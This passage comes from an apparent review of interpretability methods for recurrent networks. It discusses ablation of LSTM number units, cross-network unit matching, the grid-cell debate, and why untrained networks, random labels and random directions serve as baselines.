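Two units, both in the second layer, had an exceptional effect. Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones:

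| Sentence type | Full network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | small drop |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | small drop | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | small drop |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | small drop | 54.0% |
| Sentences from real text | 93.9% | 75.3% | small drop |

A "small drop" here is under ten percentage points. No other unit consistently brought the hard sentences down to around chance.

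Luck can't explain these results. The 1,300 units and 19 reported test sets make 24,700 comparisons, but with 600 sentences the sampling error is only one or two points, and the largest drop in the table is 44. The damage also falls on the inputs that contain the feature, as Leavitt and Morcos's strong version of the hypothesis predicts. The artificial sentences were necessary because, as the last row shows, unit 988 would have looked unimportant on real text alone.

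The researchers plotted the two units' gates only after finding the units, and the gates work much like those of the hand-built quotation cell. In unit 988, the input gate opens for a singular subject and then largely closes, so later nouns can't overwrite the stored value. The forget gate stays high until the verb. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. The weights from both units to the output layer also separate singular verbs from plural ones. Together with the ablations, the gates and output weights are far better evidence than a heatmap, because they cover what the units store, how they store it and whether the network uses it.

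Zero is probably a fair replacement value here. Each unit stores a large value for only one of the two numbers, so a unit at zero resembles one that has stored nothing. Fixing a unit at zero is harder to interpret if its value is normally far from zero, because the rest of the network then receives an input it never received in training.

### Information that several units share

Removing any single unit did little harm on easy sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". This could mean that no unit matters for these sentences, or that several units carry the same information.

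Suppose three units each add 2 to the score for a singular verb, and the network chooses the singular verb whenever the total is above 1. With all three units the total is 6. Without one it is 4, and without two it is 2, so the network still chooses correctly. Only removing all three changes the answer. Someone who removed each unit alone, and then every pair, would conclude that none of the three mattered. Testing every larger group isn't practical, since 1,300 units make 844,350 pairs and about 365 million triples.

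Lakretz and colleagues found shared information of this kind in ten other second-layer units, whose output weights separate singular and plural verbs in the same way. Each unit encodes the subject's number until another noun appears, then switches to that noun's number. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten units did, based on 1,000 such sets.

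Removing units one at a time therefore gives a minimum count. It finds two long-range number units, or 0.15% of the network, but counting the short-range units as well brings the total to 12, or 0.9%. The researchers also noticed that the two long-range units almost always hold the right number even when the network picks the wrong verb. The short-range units may outweigh them in those cases.

### Syntax units that are hard to read

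The number units need some signal for when to store a value and when to release it. To look for the source of this signal, the researchers labelled each word with the number of grammatical phrases still open at that point and trained a model to predict this depth from all 1,300 units. The model explained about 85% of the variation in depth in new data. They called the units with unusually large weights in this model "syntax units".

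Removing the syntax units together did significantly more damage than removing random sets of the same size on most types of sentence with a noun between the subject and the verb. For one type, "the boys near the car greet", the difference just missed the usual 0.05 significance threshold (p = 0.052).

However, the researchers could easily interpret the behaviour of only one of them, unit 1150. Its value rises between the subject and the verb and drops sharply afterwards, even when another clause comes in between. It also has exceptionally strong connections to the gates of units 776 and 988. While its value is high, these connections open the forget gates and close the input gates, so the two units retain the subject's number.

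Someone browsing heatmaps might have picked out unit 1150 and passed over the others, although the group as a whole affects agreement. Units that matter to a network needn't be clean, so the base rate of clean units can't be taken as the share of units that matter.

### The same role in twenty networks

All these results come from a single trained network. The 2019 paper reports in a footnote that the key findings also held for networks with other random starting weights and some different settings, but it doesn't give the number of networks.

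In a follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) studied 20 networks trained on Italian Wikipedia text. One was an existing model, and they trained the other 19 themselves, changing only the random starting weights. In each network, they ranked each of the 1,300 units by how much damage removing it did. They then removed the top unit, the top two, and so on up to the top ten.

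When a singular noun followed a plural subject, every network's accuracy fell to chance before the researchers had removed four units, and average accuracy reached chance after two. Removing more units pushed accuracy below chance because the networks then chose the singular verb most of the time. Of the 20 networks, 19 showed the same pattern of storage from subject to verb as the English network. The 95% confidence interval for this rate is about 76% to 99%.

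The units returned in a slightly different form. The English network has one unit for singular subjects and another for plural ones. In seven of the Italian networks, a single unit represents both, with negative values for singular and positive for plural, as unit 815 does in the existing model. The others rely on a unit that signals only one of the two. A network that treats subjects as singular by default needs only a plural unit. If the researchers had looked only for the English pair, they would have underestimated how regularly networks use individual units to track number.

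The result for gender was similar. In sentences where an Italian adjective has to match a distant noun, removing three units brought average performance to 0.56 for masculine subjects and 0.52 for feminine ones, where chance is 0.5.

This is the best evidence in the literature that single units in an LSTM can be both important and reproducible, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers judged the storage pattern by looking at plots, though they published the plots for all 20 networks. They also used a ranking of single-unit effects to choose which groups of units to remove, so they could still have missed three units that back one another up, as in the example above.

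### Matching units by their behaviour

The numbering of units is arbitrary, so unit 815 in one network has no special connection with unit 815 in another. Dalvi and colleagues, whose linguistic correlation analysis ranks units by their weights in a classifier, also developed a way to match units without choosing any property. They ran several networks on the same text and compared the units' values word by word. The cross-model correlation score of unit $j$ in network $i$ is its highest correlation with any unit in any other network:

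$$\text{score}(i,j) = \max_{i' \ne i,\; j'} \rho(x_{i,j},\, x_{i',j'})$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ is the list of the unit's values over the text and $\rho$ is the correlation. For each language pair, the researchers trained three networks, each with different starting weights and a different third of the data. They expected units that return in other networks to be the important ones.

Ablation supported this. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matches a human one. Removing the 50 top-ranked units, 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only about 0.5. Language models showed the same pattern. The ranking is hard to get from a single network. When units were ranked by how much they vary, or by how far they depart from their mean, less than 10% of the top 50 were the same.

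In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues extended the method to 18 networks. They ignored the sign of each correlation, so that units with opposite signs can match. They also added a stricter score, the lowest of a unit's best matches in the other networks, which is high only for units that return in every network. If a unit's best match is 0.9 in one network and 0.3 in another, the original score is 0.9 and the stricter score is 0.3.

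Many of the units that return most reliably are fairly uninteresting. In one English–Spanish network, position in the sentence explains 92% of the variation in the top-ranked unit, and the identity of the current word explains 94% in the third-ranked unit. Any unit whose activation rises steadily through a sentence will also have matches in other networks, so a high score doesn't prove that the unit is a product of training.

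Whether a unit returns also depends on the task. Bau and colleagues found a unit that separates present from past tense in an English–Arabic network. Its best matches in the other two English–Arabic networks had correlations of 0.66 and 0.57. In three networks that only had to copy English sentences, the best matches had correlations of at most 0.33 in absolute value. Translating a sentence often requires knowing its tense, which copying doesn't.

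A score can be low because other networks spread the same information over several units. To allow for this, Bau and colleagues also searched for combinations of units shared by two networks. Removing the top five combinations lowered the BLEU score by 15 points, about as much as removing 50 of the top-ranked single units. This fits Leavitt and Morcos's rival prediction that combinations matter more, although the shared combinations mostly identified specific words rather than grammar.

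### One bracket unit per network

Retraining introduces a second kind of base rate, the share of networks that contain at least one unit of a given kind. This can be very different from the share of units within a network, the base rate given in the previous section (such as Karpathy's 5%).

Bau and colleagues provide the data to compare them. In each of their 15 translation networks, they scored 500 units on whether they could tell words inside brackets or quotation marks from words outside. The score, F1, combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. Counting the best unit in each network gives these rates:

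| Minimum F1 | Networks with such a unit | Share of networks | Share of all 7,500 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 of 15 | 87% | 0.17% |
| 0.6 | 8 of 15 | 53% | 0.11% |
| 0.7 | 3 of 15 | 20% | 0.04% |

At the lowest threshold, bracket units are extremely rare, but most networks contain at least one. Reporting only one of these facts could mislead readers.

No network has a second unit above 0.5. If 13 such units were scattered at random over 15 networks, they would all land in different networks only about once in 3,000 tries, so the networks seem to develop one bracket unit each.

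The scores are modest, although Bau and colleagues show a convincing-looking heatmap of one unit and compare it with the 2015 cells. The best unit has an F1 of 0.76, equivalent to an intersection over union of about 0.61. The top unit in each of the three English–Spanish networks scores only between 0.57 and 0.72.

The share of networks that contain a given kind of unit also depends on their size. If one unit in a thousand passes a test by luck, about 64% of networks with 1,024 units would contain at least one such unit, and so would 98% of networks with 4,096 units. Finding a certain kind of unit in every large network is therefore weak evidence if the test is easy to pass.

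### Grid cells in 11,000 networks

The longest dispute about what share of networks develop a particular kind of unit concerns grid cells, which are neurons in mammal brains. As an animal explores a room, each grid cell fires at points that form a triangular lattice. Several groups trained recurrent networks on path integration, working out the current position from a starting point and a record of velocity, and reported units with similar lattices. Banino and colleagues wrote in 2018 that such patterns emerge in "a generic network trained to path integrate".

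If this is right, most networks that learn the task should have such units. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90% learned to track position, but only about 10% of those, roughly 1,000 networks, had grid-like units.

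Schaeffer and colleagues counted generously. They included a network if even one unit passed the threshold on a standard score for six-sided symmetry, and they note that units without a repeating pattern can score highly too. They also focused on designs similar to those that had produced grids before.

The most important choice was the form of the output. Each network had to report its position, and the researchers compared several ways of doing so:

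| Output the network had to produce | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Coordinates, or distance and angle | None |
| Artificial "place cells", each active in one round patch | None |
| The same, with a ring of inhibition around each patch, in the form used in earlier code | Often, if the patch had the right width |
| The same, with a closely related formula for the ring | One run in 1,086 matched the earlier code's results |
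| Place cells with several patches of varied sizes, as in real brains | None |

Two other runs differed from the successful run in the fourth row only in their random seed, and both failed. According to the lead author's summary, a patch width of 12 cm worked well with the formula from the earlier code, but grids were much rarer at 11 or 13 cm. The networks with varied place cells tracked position just as accurately as the networks with grids.

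The mathematics explains why the ring matters. Any pattern over a room is a sum of waves, and training tends to give the units the waves that are strongest in the target outputs. In one dimension, the strength of the wave with frequency $k$ in a patch with a ring is

$$\tilde f(k) = \alpha_E \sigma_E e^{-\sigma_E^2 k^2/2} - \alpha_I \sigma_I e^{-\sigma_I^2 k^2/2}$$

The first term describes the patch, with height $\alpha_E$ and width $\sigma_E$, and the second describes the wider inhibition. Without inhibition, the strength is greatest at $k = 0$, the uniform level. The one successful run had a height ratio of 3.57. With that ratio and widths of 12 and 24 cm, the strongest wave repeats about every metre and is roughly 30% stronger than the uniform level. The researcher's choice of width therefore also sets the lattice spacing.

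### The replies from the other side

The groups that had reported grid units don't claim that every design produces them. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, identify two essential conditions: the units' activity can't be negative, and the place cells have a ring of inhibition. When both hold, three quite different networks develop hexagonal grids. With the ring alone, the patterns are irregular, and with neither condition, wide place cells produce square grids. The researchers consider both conditions simple and biologically plausible.

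One of the three networks doesn't track position from velocity, but it develops the same grids. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' view that the grids come more from the chosen outputs than from the task. However, the summary of the 2023 paper's main points attributes hexagonal grids to training on path integration with nonnegative activity and doesn't mention the ring.

Sorscher and colleagues also replied directly in November 2022. This account of their reply comes from their opponents, who quote and dispute it in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023). Sorscher and colleagues argued that the theory had already predicted the failures, that place cells without a ring could produce lattices under the right settings, and that the result was stable for widths from 11 to 13 cm in networks with 4,096 units instead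 of 1,024.

Schaeffer and colleagues answered each point with new experiments. The code released with the reply did produce square lattices without a ring, but it used a more complex network that randomly switches off half of the relevant units during training. Switching off fewer units removed the lattices without harming position tracking. They also repeated their test with 4,096 units, using widths from 8 to 20 cm, and found that grids still depended heavily on the width. In larger networks, grids could be stable between 11 and 13 cm and still disappear outside that range, so the two sides' results on width may be compatible.

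Both sides now accept that learning to track position isn't enough to produce grids. They still disagree about whether the extra conditions are reasonable assumptions about the brain or build the expected result into the network. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London who wasn't involved, told the McGovern Institute that getting a network to reproduce a known result is less surprising than confirming a prediction, because networks have so many parameters.

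I think Schaeffer and colleagues are right to dispute the original claim, because "generic" implies that grids appear across a wide range of reasonable designs, and they don't. But the 10% figure depends on the mix of designs in the search, and would have been close to zero if every network had output coordinates.

For the same reason, the 10% for grid units and the 95% for Italian number units aren't directly comparable. The Italian networks shared one design and differed only in their starting weights, while the grid study changed the design itself. The number units do have one clear advantage, because the developers of the original language models chose the settings to predict text well, not to produce number units. A study that varied the design as widely as Schaeffer and colleagues did would show how large that advantage is.

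The grid networks also show that a kind of unit can matter in one network without being necessary for the task. Sorscher and colleagues found that removing the most grid-like units from a trained network made its position tracking much worse, while removing the least grid-like units had little effect. But Schaeffer and colleagues trained thousands of networks that tracked position accurately without any grid-like units.

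## Whether an untrained network shows the same units

Retraining a network changes its weights but not its architecture, so a pattern that comes from the architecture will reappear every time. To find out whether training produced a unit, a researcher has to run the same search on an untrained network. Untrained recurrent networks have surprisingly orderly hidden states, and some of their units would pass a lenient test for tracking a property of the text.

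### Order before training

In the early 1990s, several researchers trained recurrent networks on simple artificial languages and then tried to extract from them a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. They usually recorded the network's hidden state at every step, grouped similar states, and treated each group as one state of the machine.

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that this method can produce machines that exist only in the researcher's choice of groups. One of his examples is a white dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes "l" if it is left of a dividing line and "r" if it is right. In the record, each run of r's is followed by a run of l's of nearly the same length. Such runs, collected from wheels spinning at many speeds, form a language too complex for any finite-state machine,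 because the number of l's must nearly match the number of r's, which has no limit. Dividing the circle into three regions instead of two moves the language into a still more complex class, although the wheels have not changed.

Kolen also showed that states in the same group can have different futures. He started a three-unit network from 1,000 states, all within 0.01 of a central point. They all gave the same output at first, but by the seventh step some outputs differed, and by the fiftieth the states had spread across the network's whole range. An activation heatmap involves a similar choice of groups, because someone has to decide which values count as "on".

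*Fool's Gold* is about what the observer adds. Kolen went on to show that the groups appear in networks before training, according to Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2004), who explain why this happens. Most researchers start training from small random weights. In a plain recurrent network with small enough weights, reading a symbol brings any two hidden states closer together, by at least some constant factor $C$ below 1. If two texts end in the same $r$ symbols, the distance between the resulting states is therefore at most

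$$C^{\,r}\sqrt{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of units, each with a value between 0 and 1. With 16 units and $C = 0.5$, the states can be up to 2 apart after one shared symbol but only 0.125 apart after five. Texts that end in "the" will lead to similar states, whatever came before. The hidden states therefore fall into groups according to the last few symbols, and nobody had to train the network to do this. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* proves that a machine with access to only a fixed number of recent symbols can imitate such a network as closely as anyone likes.

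To measure how useful these groups are, Tiňo and colleagues ran a sequence through an untrained 16-unit network, sorted its states into at most 300 groups, and counted which symbol followed each group. They then used the counts to predict a new sequence. Their score is 0 for perfect prediction and 1 for treating all four symbols as equally likely:

| Sequence | Groups from the untrained network | Trained network | Best model with a limited memory |
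|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in a laser's brightness | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Artificial language with nesting | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Training hardly helped on the laser data. In the artificial language, every 1 needs a matching 3 and every 2 a matching 4, as in 1243, so the symbols work like two kinds of bracket. The best possible score there is 0.477, and training closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between the untrained network and that limit. An untrained baseline is therefore much easier to beat when the task requires matching distant brackets than when recent symbols are enough for good predictions.

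In *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén later extended the argument to other designs and recommended using models extracted from untrained networks as standard baselines.

### How quickly an untrained LSTM forgets

The results above are for plain networks. For an LSTM, the starting weights of the 2015 networks are enough to estimate how quickly old input fades. The figures below are calculated, not measured.

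Karpathy and colleagues drew every starting weight at random from between −0.08 and 0.08. If a network has a single layer of 512 memory cells, the widest they used, and all its biases (the constants added to each gate's weighted sum) are zero, the gates' sums stay within about 0.13 of zero. This is because each character adds only one small weight to a gate's sum, and the hidden state adds little more, since its entries are tiny. Every gate therefore stays between roughly 0.47 and 0.53. If all gates were exactly 0.5, a cell without any input from other cells would keep half its value at each step and have about 0.1% left after ten characters.

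The cells also feed one another, which slows the fading. The output gate lets half of each cell's value into the hidden state. The recurrent weights, a 512-by-512 table $W$, mix those values to produce new candidates, and the input gate lets half of each candidate into its cell. For values this small, tanh changes almost nothing, so the contribution of the old cell values is

$$c_t \approx \left(0.5 + 0.25\,W\right) c_{t-1}$$

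Some patterns of values across the cells last longer than others. When $W$ is a large random table, multiplying by it scales a persistent pattern by at most about $s\sqrt{N}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the weights. Here $s$ is $0.08/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.046, and $N$ is 512, which gives 1.045. The longest-lasting pattern therefore keeps about $0.5 + 0.25 \times 1.045 = 0.76$ of its strength at each step. It loses half its strength in two and a half characters and has roughly 6% left after ten. After 230 characters, the length of the best-known quotation, less than one part in $10^{27}$ remains.

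The formula is a special case of one for gated networks, which Fioratti, Marcaccioli and Casola derive in *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026). They use it to predict how large $s\sqrt{N}$ must be before activity in a random network stops dying out. For an LSTM with zero biases they predict 2, which closely matches their simulations. The 2015 value is only about half that, so activity at that value dies out quickly.

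If anything, 512 cells is generous, because the network that contained the quotation cell had three layers, each probably with around 230 cells. The same calculation gives 0.68 per step for a layer of that width.

In *Scalable Online Recurrent Learning Using Columnar Neural Networks*, Javed, White and Sutton (2021) needed a random network with a long memory to test a training method. They avoided LSTMs and GRUs because untrained ones, with the usual starting weights, quickly lose what they store.

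### Which cells could come from random weights

An untrained LSTM should contain plenty of cells that respond to the current character. In the 512-cell example, the current character accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in a typical cell, and each cell has its own random weight for each character. Around 30 of the cells will have a weight for the space character within 0.005 of the largest or smallest possible value. If spaces make up 18% of the text and successive characters are independent, each of these cells will have a correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5 with whether the current character is a space.

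A correlation of 0.5 is far from a clean match, but it is much higher than the cutoff in many statistical tests. In the earlier census example, the cutoff for slowly changing cells and properties was 0.104, and about four in five untrained cells would exceed that for spaces. Sliding the labels along the text wouldn't remove these matches, because the cells do respond to spaces. Only the comparison with an untrained network shows that training isn't needed to produce them. Rarer characters are harder to match. For a character that makes up 1% of the text, even a cell with the largest possible weight would reach only about 0.15.

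This supports the earlier doubt about the "www" unit, since an untrained cell with a strongly negative weight for "w" would also change sharply at the first "w". An untrained network can also produce short ramps. If a cell has a large weight for the line break, its value jumps at each one and then fades over the next few characters. The line-length cell in *War and Peace* fades over a whole line of about 70 characters, which is far too slow for these starting weights.

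The untrained network cannot have a quotation cell, partly because its memory is too short. A quotation cell must also respond to the same typewriter mark in opposite ways, switching on at the first and off at the second. With all gates near 0.5, the mark pushes a given cell in the same direction every time. If an opening mark raises the cell by 0.04, so does the closing mark, and the cell is as high just after the quotation ends as just after it starts. Weights this small make it impossible for the cell to respond differently to the two marks, because the gates would have to depend strongly on what the cell already contains, as they do in the hand-built version.

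Brackets avoid the second problem because the opening and closing characters differ. A cell could by chance have a positive weight for one and a negative weight for the other, and would then look like a bracket cell on very short examples, such as one or two characters in brackets.

The calculation also provides a baseline for the gate measurements in the 2015 paper. Several forget gates in the trained LSTM were above 0.9 almost all the time. No gate in the untrained LSTM would come close to 0.9, so training must have produced those high values. The paper also reports that gates in the first layer spent much less time near 0 or 1 than gates in the other layers, which the researchers struggled to explain. In this respect the first layer remained more like an untrained network.

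Heatmaps of the untrained network in the 2015 style might show no patterns, because the cell values would mostly be a few hundredths and nearly every character would look neutral on a colour scale from −1 to +1. Stretching the scale to fit each cell would make the patterns visible. A fair comparison therefore needs either a score that does not depend on scale, such as a correlation, or the same stretching for both networks.

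### If the forget gate starts with a bias

Many programmers start the forget gate with a bias of 1, so that the network remembers more at the beginning of training. The 2015 paper doesn't mention doing this. *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) calls it a common trick and calculates that it gives a cell a characteristic memory of about 3.7 steps. The forget gate then starts at σ(1), or 0.73, instead of 0.5. Repeating the calculation gives these figures, again from the formula and not from an experiment:

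| What fades | Forget-gate bias | Kept per step | Left after 10 characters | Left after 230 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell alone | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% | practically nothing |
| Slowest pattern, 512 cells | 0 | 0.76 | 6% | practically nothing |
| One cell alone | 1 | 0.73 | 4% | practically nothing |
| Slowest pattern, 230 cells | 1 | 0.91 | 37% | practically nothing |
| Slowest pattern, 512 cells | 1 | 0.99 | 93% | 17% |

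In the last row, however, a layer of 512 cells with this bias, the slowest pattern would take about 90 characters to lose half its strength, which is longer than a line of *War and Peace*. Some cells in an untrained network might then show a faint ramp across a whole line. The 17% remaining after 230 characters is very uncertain, though. The exact factor is 0.992. If it were 0.987, only 5% would remain, and if it were 0.997, 50% would. Two random draws of the weights could easily differ by that much.

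The formula by Fioratti and colleagues shows why the result is so sensitive. With a forget-gate bias of 1, activity stops dying out once $s\sqrt{N}$ reaches about 1.08, and the 512-cell layer is just below that, at 1.045. A layer of about 545 cells with the same range of weights would pass that threshold. The argument from fading memory would then no longer apply, and the only way to find out what the untrained network's cells do would be to run it.

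Even with a longer memory, the 512-cell layer wouldn't have a quotation cell. Its gates would stay close to their starting values, so the closing mark would still push each cell in the same direction as the opening mark. The slow patterns are also spread over many cells, so each cell would show only a small part of each pattern, mixed with its response to recent characters.

### Comparisons of trained and untrained networks

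Researchers have also compared trained and untrained recurrent networks experimentally, though mostly by testing the whole hidden state. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained LSTMs on several tasks and compared them with LSTMs that kept their random starting weights and had all biases set to zero. They trained classifiers on the 1,000-number hidden states to predict each word's part of speech and its "supertag", one of 1,327 detailed labels for how a word combines with its neighbours.

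The table gives the better of two untrained networks, the best trained network, and the accuracy from assigning each word its most common label. The classifiers learned from all the labelled sentences, 10% of them or 1%:

| Property | Sentences used | Most common label | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | All | 89.9% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
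| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertag | All | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

With all the sentences, an untrained network achieved more than half of the trained network's improvement over always guessing the most common label. Someone who reported only the 93.1% for supertags could easily credit all of it to training. With 1% of the sentences, the untrained network did no better than guessing the most common label, while the trained one was still far ahead.

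Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifiers were memorising combinations of neighbouring words. An untrained state preserves a trace of those words, and with enough labelled examples a classifier can learn the label for each combination. To check, they trained classifiers to name the word a few places before or after the current one. The untrained networks did better at this than any trained network, which fits the calculation above. The networks' starting weights ranged from −0.1 to 0.1, with 500 cells in each direction, so the slowest pattern would keep about 0.82 of its strength per word and lose half in three or four words.

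An untrained baseline also has to share the trained network's architecture, including the direction of reading. The untrained networks read each sentence in both directions, so they had access to the words on either side. They scored slightly higher on supertags than the 84.9% reached by a language model that was trained on 63 million sentences but read only from left to right. Because of this difference in architecture, the result doesn't show that training did nothing for the language model.

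In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) made a similar comparison for speech. Two of their three models had recurrent GRU layers, one trained to match spoken captions to pictures and the other to transcribe speech. The researchers tried to predict phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, from the trained models and from copies with random weights.

Chrupała and colleagues found that the gap between trained and random recurrent models depended on the span of time they examined. When they used the state at a single moment, the random models did nearly as well as the trained ones. When they averaged the states over a whole utterance and predicted which phonemes it contained, the trained models did clearly better from the first recurrent layer onward. Averaging leaves the random states close to zero, so little information survives. The researchers note that using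 only the first method would have led them to conclude that learning has just a weak effect on how recurrent models encode sounds.

An activation heatmap shows one moment at a time, like the method that separated trained and random networks least. But the current phoneme is a property of the current input, like the identity of the current character, so the result is weak evidence about cells that have to remember something from much earlier.

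Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, looked at sequences of states instead of single ones. They trained plain recurrent networks to predict strings in which the "words" AB, ABCD and CDAB appear among many E's. An E follows CD at the end of ABCD, but an A follows it at the start of CDAB, so a network has to remember what came before CD to predict the next letter.

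The researchers grouped each unit's values into a few levels, wrote the state of the whole network as a string of digits, and searched for strings that often occurred together. Over ten runs, the trained networks had more distinct states and more recurring sequences of states than the untrained ones. This suggests that training adds states distinguishing the two uses of CD. The untrained networks were more repetitive, as one would expect if their states mostly reflect the last letter or two.

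Kolen's warning applies here, because the number of distinct states depends on how finely the researchers divide each unit's range. Wu and colleagues found more recurring sequences than words and say their grouping method may be partly responsible. Using the same method on both kinds of network makes the difference between them more trustworthy than either count alone.

All three studies test whole states, so they don't provide a base rate of clean units in untrained networks. A classifier with access to 1,000 units can combine weak signals from hundreds of them, none of which would look clean on its own. The untrained scores therefore tend to overstate what someone would find by inspecting units one at a time. Measuring the single-unit baseline would take little compute because it requires no training. A researcher could create 20 LSTMs using the 2015 weight initialization, run them over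 *War and Peace*, score every cell against the same list of properties as the trained cells, and report both distributions.

### Random labels

An untrained network shows what the architecture contributes, while a control task shows how easily the search itself can succeed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, keep the trained network but replace the real labels with random ones. Each word has the same label wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always be in category 7. Nothing in the network's training would have taught it these categories, and a classifier can predict them only by memorising words. They subtract the classifier's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real task and call the difference "selectivity".

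Durrani and colleagues ran a control task of this kind on ELMo, using arbitrary labels. Selectivity was about 19 points with all the units and roughly twice that with only the 368 top-ranked units.

The same idea works for a search over single units. Suppose a researcher finds a cell that correlates at 0.45 with whether the current character is a vowel. As a control, the researcher could pick random sets of letters that are as common as the vowels and find the best cell for each. If random sets often reach 0.4, the vowel cell is unremarkable. Shifting the labels along the text wouldn't reveal this. It breaks the link between characters and labels, so almost any cell that responds to characters will correlate better with the real labels than with the shifted ones.

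Random labels for characters are too easy a comparison for a quotation cell, which has to remember whether a quotation is open. A better control would use an arbitrary character about as common as the quotation mark, and switch the label between "on" and "off" each time that character appears. These labels come in long runs, like quotations, and also require a cell to respond to the same character in opposite ways, but tracking them doesn't help the network predict text. If the best cell for real quotations scores 0.9 and the best cell for any of 100 arbitrary characters scores 0.2, the quotation cell reflects something about the text that helped the network predict it.

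### Random directions

Researchers who score single units assume that a single unit is a sensible thing to score. They can test this by replacing the units with random directions, each a weighted sum of all the units with weights drawn at random. They generate as many directions as there are units, score them against the same properties, and compare the best scores with those of the single units.

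Suppose one of 512 cells tracks quotations perfectly, and the others have the same variance but are uncorrelated with quotations and with one another. A random direction includes only a small part of the quotation cell, so its typical correlation with quotations is about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.04. The best of 512 random directions would reach about 0.14, compared with 1 for the quotation cell. But if the information were spread evenly over the cells, the best random direction would do about as well as the best cell, and there would be no reason to describe the network cell by cell.

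If a network updates its units using only weighted sums, without gates or squashing functions, a researcher can replace the units with mixtures of them, adjust the weights to compensate, and get exactly the same behaviour. The choice of units is therefore arbitrary, so any interpretable unit would be a coincidence.

The gates of an LSTM prevent this, because each one multiplies a single cell. Take a quotation cell A, which must keep its value at a space, and a word-length cell B, which must reset there. Their forget gates should be 1 and 0. Now try to store the same information in two mixed cells, A + B and A − B. At a space, both should become A. Since

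$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + B) + \tfrac{1}{2}(A - B)$$

each mixed cell would have to keep half its own value and take half of the other's. A forget gate can't do this, because it can only multiply its own cell by a number. The network could route the missing half through its recurrent weights and input gates, but separate cells for A and B are much simpler. Training therefore has a reason to put information that the network keeps and erases at different times into different cells.

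This leads to a testable prediction that single cells in an untrained LSTM with zero biases should be no cleaner than random directions, because all the gates are near 0.5 and affect every cell in the same way. Single cells might even look slightly worse, since a cell's weight for the space can't exceed 0.08, while the best of 512 random directions would have a weight of about 0.14 and a correlation with spaces of about 0.65, compared with 0.5 for a cell. If training makes individual cells meaningful, the best cells should overtake the best random directions as training proceeds. Comparing both with the untrained baseline would show whether training added information about quotations and whether it put that information in single cells.

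In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked at the images that most strongly activated single units and random directions in image networks, and found both sets equally coherent. In *Network Dissection*, David Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead scored units against a large set of labelled images. When they replaced the units with random mixtures of them, far fewer matched a labelled concept. Scoring can therefore reveal a difference that looking at the top images misses, although the result may not carry over to LSTMs because these image networks have no LSTM gates.

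### Convincing descriptions of random transformers

Research on transformers in 2025 made the importance of random networks clearer. Many researchers had by then switched from studying single units to using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A language model then writes a description of each direction, and an automatic test scores how well the description predicts where the direction is active.

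Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, applied this method to transformers with random weights. The descriptions scored about as well as those for trained transformers, probably for the same reason that an untrained LSTM has last-character detectors. A random transformer still passes on the identity of the current word, so the autoencoder can find a direction that is active on one particular word. A description such as "active on the word 'river'" can therefore be accurate even though training didn't create the direction.

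*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as one case of a wider problem. Other methods, including classifiers and even some causal tests, can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. The scores in these studies are correct, since the directions do match their descriptions, but a high score isn't evidence of what a network has learned. Similarly, the 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues report for descriptions of transformer neurons would be more informative alongside the accuracy for neurons in a random copy of the same model.

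## Whether visual inspection misleads its users

Comparing a network with an untrained copy shows how much of a unit's apparent interpretability comes from the architecture. Some of it can also come from the person browsing the units, who makes many small choices after seeing part of the data, each of which can make a unit look more interpretable.

### Choices in a browsing session

Suppose that a user of LSTMVis wants to know whether a network tracks noun phrases. The tool looks for units that are on throughout a phrase the user has selected, so the user has to choose:

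- a layer of the network
- a phrase to start from
- the threshold above which a unit counts as on
- whether the units must be off just before the phrase, just after it, or both
- which of the selected units to keep
- which matching passages to show to other people

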